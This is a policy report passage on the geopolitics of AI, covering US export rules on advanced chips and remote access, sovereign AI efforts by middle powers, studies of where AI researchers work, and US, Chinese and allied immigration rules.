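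Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, as qualifying for AI chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 also qualify, but only for 270 days, until about April 2027. By then they must have become American companies or applied for approval.

The rule against remote use of chips by Chinese companies, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is much broader. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions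 of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so the limit works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit leaves Chinese customers room for modest projects. Operators cannot get around the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. They can still sell Chinese companies capacity used only to recommend products or videos.

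| Destination | Licence needed for advanced AI chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies, such as Japan and most of Europe | Only if a data centre will serve Chinese or other restricted companies above the limit | 19 November 2026 |
| UAE | Yes, except for approved government agencies and companies | 14 July 2026 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for American-headquartered recipients, subject to reporting | 19 November 2026 |
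| About 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia | Yes | 2023, restored on 19 November 2026 |

The limit on serving Chinese companies applies in every row. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the bureau chose the five countries in the third row because it thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up in China, and that the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The rules can also hurt allies that the table doesn't restrict. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli chip designers cannot get the "authorized" status that lets factories ship their most advanced designs without a licence, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption.

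The rule also covers machines that are already running. A foreign data centre that bought its chips legally needs an American licence before it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre refuses to tell them, the bureau presumes that the suppliers know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

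This may not survive in court. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its authority, and it had asked Congress for a new law to cover it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress hasn't passed one. The administration also seems to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to announce about its own rule.

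The November rule also formally abolished the Biden-era rule, including its special control on exporting model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington therefore now watches the chips in a foreign data centre more closely than the models on them. That makes sense if the main danger is China training its own models on rented chips, but it does little about the theft of American models.

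### When an ally's capability helps

An ally that is good at AI can tell the leading country things it doesn't know. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and each institute brought specialists the other lacked. Intelligence agencies that already share intercepted messages can also share AI tools for reading them.

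Allied capability also protects the leader against disasters. If an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, chip factories in Japan would be valuable to American companies even if Japan owned them all. Allied markets spread the cost of research over more customers. A model that costs $5 billion to train costs $50 per user if 100 million people use it, but $10 if allied markets bring the number to 500 million.

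These benefits depend on the ally's decisions. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and the United States needed the Dutch government's agreement to keep them from China. Allies also make rules that American companies dislike. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted files, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers in response. A similar demand for model weights would create a serious security problem, even if it came from a friendly ally.

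An ally can also resell what it buys, or fail to stop its companies from doing so. Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. In the worst case, the ally changes sides. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran in the 1970s. After the 1979 revolution, a hostile government flew them against Iraq for years, despite losing its American supplier.

A rough calculation can show how much trust a project needs. Let $b$ be the leader's benefit if the ally remains reliable, $c$ its loss if the ally does not, and $p$ the probability that it does. The project is worthwhile if

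$$pb > (1-p)c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a leading country would gain 10 from placing computing in an allied country but could lose 40 if the ally proved unreliable, it should go ahead only if it is more than 80% sure of the ally. If keeping its best model weights at home cuts the possible loss to 10, it needs to be only 50% sure. These invented numbers illustrate why a government might sensibly put ordinary computing in a country where it would never store its most dangerous model. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a data centre requires trusting an ally for much less time than a laboratory that trains a generation of researchers.

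### Why middle powers want their own AI

An ally has to consider whether it can trust the leader. Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning AI they can keep using and keep private whatever a foreign government decides. France, India and the UAE have backed domestic models or data centres with this aim.

Their strongest argument is that dependence lets another country cut off access. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court, but European officials took this as a warning. Keeping data in France does not remove the dependence if the company holding it is American. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that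 French data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

Supporters also point to languages that big companies neglect. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has tens of thousands of speakers. A domestic model can save money even if few people use it, because a government with an acceptable alternative can refuse a high price. Building one also trains engineers, who may be worth more to the country than the model.

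The usual objection to a country building its own AI is cost. The European Union plans to raise €20 billion for up to five very large data centres, less than a tenth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. A national model that lags well behind the frontier may be fine for answering tax questions but of little use against an attacker with a better model. Owning a data centre also doesn't make a country independent if the centre runs on American chips, because the November rule still applies.

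Many governments therefore settle for independence in only one part of the system. Singapore's national AI programme used to adapt American open-weight models to South-East Asian languages, but in November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Like Cursor's makers, it still needs a foreign developer for the next version.

The effect on the United States depends heavily on whose technology these countries use. A sovereign data centre that uses Nvidia chips earns money for an American company and leaves Washington with some influence. This is why a July 2025 executive order promotes exports of complete American AI packages. But each new condition Washington places on chips that a country has already paid for gives that country's government another reason to look for a different supplier.

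## Where AI researchers train, work and move

Researchers who move to another country take know-how with them that chip export licences do not cover. Most of the figures in the debate about where they go come from four studies. One finds that more of the field's leading researchers now work in China than in the United States. Another finds that nearly nine in ten of the Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 still are. Both findings are probably right, because the shift towards China has come mainly from researchers who stay there instead of going abroad.

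Most studies of how AI researchers move between countries treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, because universities are easier to look up than citizenship. A Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley therefore counts as American.

### Authors at NeurIPS

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment published the most recent of the four studies in September 2026. They recorded where 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had first studied and where they worked. China employed 41% of the 10,280 and the United States 34%. In 2022 the United States had employed 46% and China 27%. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* notes that Ma and Yang record people's jobs in the year after each conference, so the newest figures describe 2026.

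MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, started the series with the 2019 conference. The table's 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the rest come from the Carnegie Endowment and Hindustan Times.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
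| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The Economist separately counted more than 4,000 authors at the 2025 conference and put the share who began in China at 51%, up from 29% in 2019, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. Carnegie's figure for 2025 is six points higher, so the exact level is uncertain, but the trend is much the same.

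The samples behind the table were collected differently. For 2019, MacroPolo drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted and looked up every author. For 2025, Ma and Yang used AI tools to collect details of about 40% of all authors, a method that relied on authors having structured profiles of their education and jobs. Sampling error is small in a sample this large, but people with such profiles may differ from those without them. China leads by about 660 people in the 2025 sample. For the two countries to tie overall, the United States would need to lead by about 4.3 percentage points among the 15,397 authors left out. That is possible, but the missing authors would have to be quite unlike those in the sample.

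The two Carnegie texts also give different figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang put the United States at 42% and China at 28%, while Ma and Yang put them at 46% and 27%. The American share has therefore fallen by either 8 or 12 points since then, and China has overtaken the United States in both accounts.

A more serious problem is that researchers can drop out of the count without moving. Google topped Carnegie's ranking of institutions in 2022, and Peking University topped it in 2025. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. If American companies stop publishing while Chinese universities keep rewarding conference papers, the American share falls even though no one has changed jobs. Nobody has measured how much of the change this explains.

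Conference authors are also a poor guide to who works at a particular laboratory. In The Economist's analysis, about 35% of researchers at American AI institutions were Chinese. But only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university, while 50% of the first team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory was Chinese on a leaked list, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). A few hundred people at a handful of companies build the frontier models, so a sample of 10,280 authors could miss a shift among them.

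### How China can lose researchers and still employ the most

Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures compare where researchers took their first degrees with where they work now, rather than counting moves made in one year, so a professor who left Beijing in 1995 counts the same as a graduate who left last summer. China's net loss is the difference between the 5,903 people in the sample who took their first degrees there and the roughly 4,174 who work there.

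Let $O$ be the number of people in the sample who took a first degree in a country, $L$ the number of those who now work elsewhere, and $A$ the number who studied elsewhere first and now work there. The number working in the country is

$$W = O - L + A$$

and the net flow is $W - O$, or $A - L$. A country can have the largest $W$ in the world and a negative net flow, so long as $O$ is big enough. Hindustan Times gives the first row below. The other rows follow from Carnegie's percentages, including the unrounded ones in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, and are correct to about the nearest ten for 2022 and the nearest thirty for 2025.

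| China, authors in the sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China ($O$) | 1,460 | 5,903 |
| Of these, now work elsewhere ($L$) | 630 | 1,830 |
| First degree elsewhere, now work in China ($A$) | 20 | 100 |
| Work in China ($W$) | 850 | 4,170 |
| Net flow ($A - L$) | −610 | −1,730 |

China's net loss of AI researchers nearly tripled, but the sample more than tripled. The loss fell from 42% to 29% of all researchers in the sample who took a first degree in China.

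The same counts show how much of China's rise came from having more graduates and how much from keeping them. Chinese-origin authors who work in China made up this share of the whole sample in each year:

$$2022: \; 0.463 \times 0.57 \approx 26\% \qquad 2025: \; 0.574 \times 0.69 \approx 40\%$$

The rise is about 13 points before rounding. Growth in the pool alone, with retention still at 57%, would have produced a rise of about 6 points. Better retention alone, with the pool's share unchanged, would have produced a rise of between 5 and 6 points. The remaining point or so comes from the two together. The two causes therefore mattered about equally, and neither alone would have put China ahead. American policy can influence whether Chinese graduates leave home, but it has almost no influence over how many graduates China produces. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science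 and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网.

The American share of authors fell, but the number working in America probably rose. The Hindustan Times counted 9,617 NeurIPS authors in 2022. If both samples are representative, the number working in the United States rose from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China rose from about 2,600 to 10,400.

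Only 34% of the authors who work in the United States took their first degrees there, whereas 97% of those who work in China took theirs in China. The United States keeps 89% of its own graduates, but there are too few of them to fill its laboratories. If foreigners stopped coming, the United States would be hit hard, while China would hardly be affected.

Carnegie also reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio deserves little weight. Only about 20 people in the 2022 sample had come to China from abroad, so a few more or fewer Americans would change it a lot.

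Pay may help explain why more people stay, along with China's booming AI industry and American visa rules. Ma told an interviewer that pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The figures can't separate these causes because they record where people ended up, not which jobs or visas they were offered.

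### Chinese researchers already in America

Sheehan and Zhuang asked whether the United States is losing the Chinese researchers it already has. Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, exactly 100 had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang used LinkedIn and personal websites to find where each of them worked in 2025.

Of the 100 researchers the study followed, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors and six are finishing doctorates or in junior research posts. The study's design is better than Carnegie's for studying departures because it follows the same people over time. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates have stayed long term, so political tension after 2019 seems to have changed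 little for this group.

With only 100 people in the group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classify institutions by their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as working for an American institution. Everyone in the group had reached America by 2019, so the result doesn't cover students who have since decided not to come. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States is losing ground with those students.

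A headcount also treats all departures as equal. The ten who left for Chinese institutions include two company founders, two leaders at large technology firms and five professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. After returning to China, he founded Moonshot in 2023 and helped create its Kimi models, which helped Cursor's makers build their product. The United States therefore got some benefit from his work after he left, but it has no say over what he does next.

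Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and helped devise ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, which many AI agents now use. He then worked on agents at OpenAI, and in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made him its chief AI scientist. ReAct was already public, so Chinese developers could use it without hiring Yao. By hiring him, Tencent could hope to gain his judgement about which unpublished approaches are worth trying, which is much harder to get from papers.

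Another AI researcher called Yao Shunyu also studied at Tsinghua. He trained as a physicist and worked at Anthropic. He objected publicly to Anthropic's statements about China, but when he left in 2025 he joined another Western laboratory, Google DeepMind. A program that matches researchers by name could easily confuse the two.

### The people behind DeepSeek

In the third study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people who are named on DeepSeek's seven main papers, for the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University. They found past affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. A year earlier, when they studied DeepSeek's first five papers, the share was 55.2%.

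This is good evidence that a company can build a model close to the frontier mostly with people who never trained abroad. It also covers laboratory staff, whom the conference samples largely miss. But not everyone who signs a DeepSeek paper is a researcher. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) shows that the paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors, of whom 30 labelled data and 17 worked on business and compliance. Foreign experience may also be more common among the company's core staff. Only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

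A study of DeepSeek's authors can't show whether the United States has a retention problem, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and the study misses nearly everyone who stayed in America. The Hoover Institution also concludes that there is such a problem, on the grounds that most of the 80 authors with some American affiliation are now in China. Suppose 10,000 Chinese researchers go to America, 9,000 stay, and 50 of the 1,000 who return join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek would find that all 50 had returned, and it would find the same if 5,000 had gone home. Measuring the share who return requires starting with the researchers who went to America, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

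The Hoover Institution finds that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, a surprisingly low share for a Chinese company. Some of the others may have left DeepSeek or contributed from abroad, but errors in the data probably explain part of the gap. Zegart and Johnston took career histories from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that has to work out whether papers under the same name have the same author. Their first study placed DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at the drug company Otsuka. It listed a Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where a well-known climate scientist has that name. It also showed Wenfeng Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, although profiles of DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, describe a career spent in China.

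When the catalogue merges two people into one, the record combines their affiliations and citations. Such mistakes would make the share of authors with purely Chinese careers look too low, so they don't weaken the study's main finding. But they do cast doubt on the claim that authors with American ties are the most accomplished, with an average of 4,108 citations each. A merged record is more likely to include an American university, and it will also have more citations.

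### The reported 89% fall in moves to the United States

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The only series the report prints is net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, and Stanford HAI's online summary, *Research and Development*, also puts the claim above a chart of net flows. The 89% drop may therefore be in net flow, although most readers will take it to mean that 89% fewer people arrive.

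Net flow can fall sharply even if arrivals don't change. Suppose 1,000 people arrive in a year and 764 leave, for a net flow of 236. If arrivals stay at 1,000 and departures rise to 974, the net flow falls to 26, a drop of 89%. The real fall could be due to fewer arrivals, more departures or both.

Stanford HAI's figure for the net flow of AI researchers into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% fall since 2017 refers to the same series, the 2017 figure must have been about 236, so the net flow rose for some years before it fell sharply, and "since 2017" wrongly suggests a long decline. The figures are 12-month averages in multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that 26.0 means 26 people a month, or 312 over the year, compared with nearly 3,900 at the peak. A net gain of 312 would be about 0.14% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors that Stanford HAI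 counts in the United States, so in 2025 the country gained only slightly more researchers than it lost.

The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks about 658,000 AI specialists through public career records. When someone's record has no recent updates, Zeki assumes that the person still lives at the last known address. People often update their profiles months after a move, so the latest year may miss both arrivals and departures, which would make the net flow look closer to zero than it is. Part of the 80% fall in one year could therefore disappear as people update their profiles.

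Zeki also leaves out talent in China, which limits what the series can show about movement between China and the United States. The same omission explains why Stanford HAI, whose ranking doesn't include China, puts the United States first for AI talent while Carnegie finds more in China. Digital Science, a data company that does include China, counts 51,000 active AI researchers there and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. But students make up 47% of China's leading AI researchers in Digital Science's data, compared with 30% of those in Western countries, VnEconomy reports.

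Like Zeki's figure, LinkedIn data in the appendix to the same Stanford report show the United States gaining AI workers, at 1.07 for every 10,000 LinkedIn members. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists two AI engineering skills or has held an AI job, a much broader group than Zeki's.

### Allies and smaller countries

About two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors who work in the United States came from abroad, so other countries could in principle replace some of the Chinese researchers who no longer come. India looks like the obvious candidate because it produced 411 of the authors in Carnegie's 2025 sample and kept only 10% of them. But its share of the world's elite researchers fell from 6.2% to 4%, and Carnegie finds that the share of Indian talent working in the United States also fell.

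South Korea keeps 77% of its graduates, the second-highest rate after the United States. Its leading science university, KAIST, has climbed twelve places since 2022 to third in Carnegie's ranking of institutions that produce top talent. Singapore's two main universities have entered the top 20. Europe keeps 60%, and Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped off Carnegie's list. Canada attracted many researchers around 2020, but by 2025 it had a net loss of about seven a month, according to Stanford HAI.

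A Korean researcher who stays in Seoul lowers the American share of AI researchers as much as a Chinese researcher who stays in Beijing, but the effect on American power is quite different. The Korean may work on memory chips that American data centres need, and the US government can ask South Korea for help in a crisis. A talent ranking that lists countries separately can't show this difference, and it probably makes the American position look weaker than it is.

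## Immigration rules as an instrument of competition

A government can influence where AI researchers work by deciding who may enter, on what terms they may stay, and sometimes whether they may leave. Since 2020 the United States has kept out some Chinese graduate students, and it is now trying to make staying much more expensive for foreigners of every nationality. China has created a visa for young foreign scientists and given itself new powers to stop its own experts from leaving.

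Rules on admitting foreign students need to fit with rules on letting them stay. A country that admits students and then makes it hard for them to stay pays part of the cost of training them while other countries benefit, which is arguably worse than not admitting them.

### Getting into the United States

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The proclamation defines this strategy as Beijing's effort to acquire foreign technology and put it to military use. Ties include funding from such an organisation, and past or present study, research or employment there. Undergraduates and green card holders are exempt, as are people in fields that officials consider irrelevant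 to the strategy. The ban has no end date, and President Biden left it in force.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2020 that the ban would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. The ban is a blunt test because it depends on where people studied and who paid them. It can exclude students from universities with military links even if they have never worked on a weapon, and still admit a spy with a degree from somewhere else. The US government has also sent mixed signals. In May 2025 the State Department promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and three months later Trump said that 600,000 of them would be welcome.

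People who come to the United States to work often need an H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs. Congress caps most new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, but universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt. The usual fees ranged from $1,700 to $4,500, according to TechTarget's *U.S. court block of H-1B visa fee adds to uncertainty*. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they bring in from abroad. His proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a person, a company or an industry in the national interest.

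The courts have disagreed about whether Trump had the power to impose the $100,000 H-1B fee. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains that a judge in Washington ruled for the government in December 2025, because presidents have wide authority over the entry of foreigners. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states. He concluded that it was a tax, which Trump had no authority to impose. In July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government appealed.

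Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee for another year anyway in September 2026. Twelve days later, a California judge blocked federal agencies from enforcing it until they complete the normal rulemaking process, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. The government has appealed that order too, and three appeals courts now have cases about the fee (National Herald, *H-1B $100,000 fee case*, 2026). Employers did not have to pay as of 4 December, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). But the immigration agency says it intends to collect the money if it wins, so an employer hiring from abroad can't be sure what a new researcher will cost.

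The government is preparing a separate fee that may be harder to challenge because this time it is using the normal process. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes to charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for people with advanced American degrees. The department says the fee is meant to recover some of the cost of running the immigration system.

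The blocked payment mostly affects workers hired from abroad, including those hired by universities. The proposed fee would exempt universities, but it would also apply to a foreign student who finishes a doctorate at Stanford and joins a nearby start-up. Since many foreign AI researchers first come to the United States as students, the proposed fee could have a greater effect on who works in American AI.

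### Staying after a degree

Foreign graduates usually begin work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them take jobs related to their studies without a work visa. OPT lasts a year, and science and engineering graduates can get another two. Business Standard's *US student visa rule struck down* (2026) confirms that this arrangement is still available. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any subsequent one. If the extra two years count as subsequent OPT, the new fees for a science graduate who used all three years and then got an H-1B visa would total $203,265.

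A frontier laboratory could afford the fees, given what it already pays its researchers, but a company of six people probably couldn't. The fees might therefore concentrate foreign talent in the largest companies without driving much of it out of the country, although some graduates would surely leave.

A change in how the US government selects H-1B workers helps many AI researchers. When applications exceeded the cap, the government used to choose among them at random. Under a rule it finalized in December 2025, applications at the highest of four wage levels get four entries each in the lottery, while those at the lowest get one. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that this would raise the chance of selection at the top level from about 30% to 61% and cut it at the bottom level to 15%. The levels compare a salary with others in the same occupation and area, so a new graduate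 whom a leading laboratory pays very well can reach the top level. Applicants from a start-up that pays mostly in shares are less likely to be selected.

The Labor Department wants to raise the wage levels. The lowest would go from the 17th percentile of local pay to the 34th, and the highest from the 67th to the 88th. If the lottery used the new levels, some researchers would drop a level and lose entries even if their salaries stayed the same.

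Courts have also preserved the rules that let students finish long courses. The government tried to admit students for no more than four years at a time, which would have made many doctoral students apply for an extension midway through their research. A Massachusetts judge struck down the four-year limit on 16 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*. A day later, another judge suspended new limits on students' internships, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026).

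A researcher on a work visa eventually needs to renew it or get a green card. Officials reviewing an extension normally accept an earlier approval if the job and employer are the same. Nairametrics' *US proposes tougher H-1B visa extension reviews, could reopen approved cases* (2026) reports a proposal to end this practice, which could affect about 208,000 petitions a year. The government expects the change to produce about 6,000 extra requests for evidence, or 3% of those petitions, so the practical effect may be smaller than the headline suggests.

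Green cards are a more serious obstacle. For most workers, the employer must first show that no suitable American is available. A November 2026 proposal would require at least 90 days of recruitment, according to Masuda, Funai, Eifert & Mitchell's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026) reports that the Labor Department has also stopped processing applications from eight companies, including Microsoft, citing a federal investigation. Very accomplished researchers can use green card categories that don't require a search for American workers. But the law also limits each country's share of green cards, and some Indian applicants face waits of decades.

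This was the position in early December 2026:

| Stage | American rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Ban on Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military links | In force since June 2020 |
| Entry | $100,000 payment for H-1B workers hired from abroad | Courts have blocked it, appeals continue |
| Entry and staying | Higher chance of an H-1B for better-paid workers | In force |
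| Entry and staying | $103,265 fee for each H-1B petition under the cap | Proposed |
| Staying | Fees of $70,000 and $30,000 for work after a degree | Proposed |
| Staying | Four-year limit on students' admission | A court struck it down |
| Staying | Full review at each visa extension | Proposed |

The effects of immigration rules on AI are hard to isolate. Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* reports that about 57,000 Indians received new H-1B approvals last fiscal year, 28% fewer than in 2024. But many of the missing workers would have been employees of Indian outsourcing companies, and few of those do frontier research.

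The United States rarely stops foreigners from going home. To protect technology, it relies mainly on trade secrets law and on export rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. A chip company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer in its California office can see certain designs. These rules let the government grant someone a visa without giving them access to everything.

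### China's new visa and its exit rules

China introduced the K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreigners in science and technology. Applicants need a degree in those fields from a well-known university or research institute, or a teaching or research post at one. They don't need an employer to invite them. The regulation allows them to take part in scientific exchange, start companies and do business, but it doesn't clearly let them take an ordinary job.

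The visa removes one of several obstacles to recruiting foreign researchers. Most workplaces use Chinese, permanent residence is rare, and many young Chinese people complained online that the government was inviting competitors while they could not find work. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) concludes from the very small number of arrivals that recruitment is not going well. Weak recruitment from abroad matters less to China than it would to the United States, because nearly all of China's AI researchers earned their first degrees in China.

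China's exit rules could strengthen its position. A 2012 law already let the government stop citizens from leaving if officials thought they might endanger national security. According to Infocom, new rules let it keep citizens in the country for months or years if they breach export controls and threaten China's industrial or technological security. This gives officials another legal basis for the kind of travel ban they imposed on two of Manus's founders.

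An exit ban keeps people in China, but it may also discourage others from coming back. A Chinese researcher in California who returns to Beijing for two years, or just visits for a family wedding, has to consider the chance of not being allowed to leave. If enough people worry about this, the rules will increase the number who stay in America. Nobody has yet measured how the rules affect the number who return, and they are too new for a good study.

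### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Other countries have tried to attract the people American rules discourage. Britain's Global Talent visa lets established or promising researchers come without a job offer, usually after an approved body has endorsed them. Many can settle permanently after three years. Britain's High Potential Individual visa is open to recent graduates of roughly 100 leading foreign universities, including several in China. It lasts three years for those with a doctorate and two for others.

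Britain also restricts who can study or research sensitive subjects, including some relevant to advanced weapons. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreigners to get security clearance first. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries are exempt. The scheme is more precise than the American ban because it examines the proposed research as well as the applicant, though a student can still change research topics after arriving.

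Canada's Global Talent Stream aims to process work permits for certain technical jobs in two weeks. In July 2023 Canada also offered open work permits to 10,000 people who held American H-1B visas, and it filled every place within two days. The government again promised a faster route for H-1B holders in its November 2025 budget. Yet Canada was losing slightly more AI specialists than it gained in 2025. People who enter on an easy visa may still leave if American companies pay much more.

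The EU Blue Card requires a job offer and a minimum salary, which varies by member state. Since the EU revised the rules in 2021, experienced computing specialists can qualify without a degree, and holders can move to another participating country after a year. Separate rules give foreign researchers and graduates at least nine months after finishing their research or studies to look for work or start a business. Germany issues most Blue Cards, while Denmark and Ireland don't take part.

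The United States could even gain when an ally or close partner, such as Canada or a European country, grants a visa to a researcher who would otherwise have gone to a Chinese laboratory.

### The case for restriction

The case of Linwei Ding supports the security argument. Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google in California, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials could pressure a researcher's relatives in China even if the researcher is loyal to the host country.

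A visa ban is a limited defence against theft from American laboratories. It cannot stop hackers working from China, and officials reading a student's application have little chance of spotting someone who will decide to steal years later. Still, a ban reduces the number of people inside those laboratories whom the Chinese government can pressure, and the loss from one theft could be very large.

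Researchers can also help a rival without stealing anything. They learn which experiments failed, how to run a large training project and whom to hire, and they can use this knowledge at home, as Yang Zhilin did at Moonshot.

Some evidence suggests that cutting contact slows a rival. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans with similar ones who had worked with Europeans. After the United States began prosecuting academics with undisclosed ties to China in 2018, the average quality of the first group's papers fell. It fell more among the most productive researchers and in fields where Americans led. The study concerns collaboration across borders rather than visas, but it supports the idea that China benefits from access to American science.

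Trump's H-1B proclamation argues mainly that foreign workers displace Americans. He cited the growth in foreign science and technology workers, from 1.2 million in 2000 to almost 2.5 million in 2019, and a study that found entry-level H-1B workers were paid 36% less than regular staff. He also argued that low wages discourage Americans from entering science, which would weaken the country's technological lead. Most of his evidence concerns outsourcing companies, so it has little bearing on a researcher whom OpenAI wants to hire. A high fee would at least let companies keep hiring the best-paid people while making low-paid substitutes too expensive.

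One of his sources supports the claim that some workers lose from immigration, but not the claim that the country does. He cited *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.*, a 2017 study by John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales, for the claim that American computer scientists' wages would have been 2.6% to 5.1% higher in 2001 without immigration, and their employment 6.1% to 10.8% higher. The three researchers built a model of the economy and simulated what would have happened without the immigrants. The same simulation found that Americans as a whole were better off with the immigrants, because companies produced more and consumers paid less.

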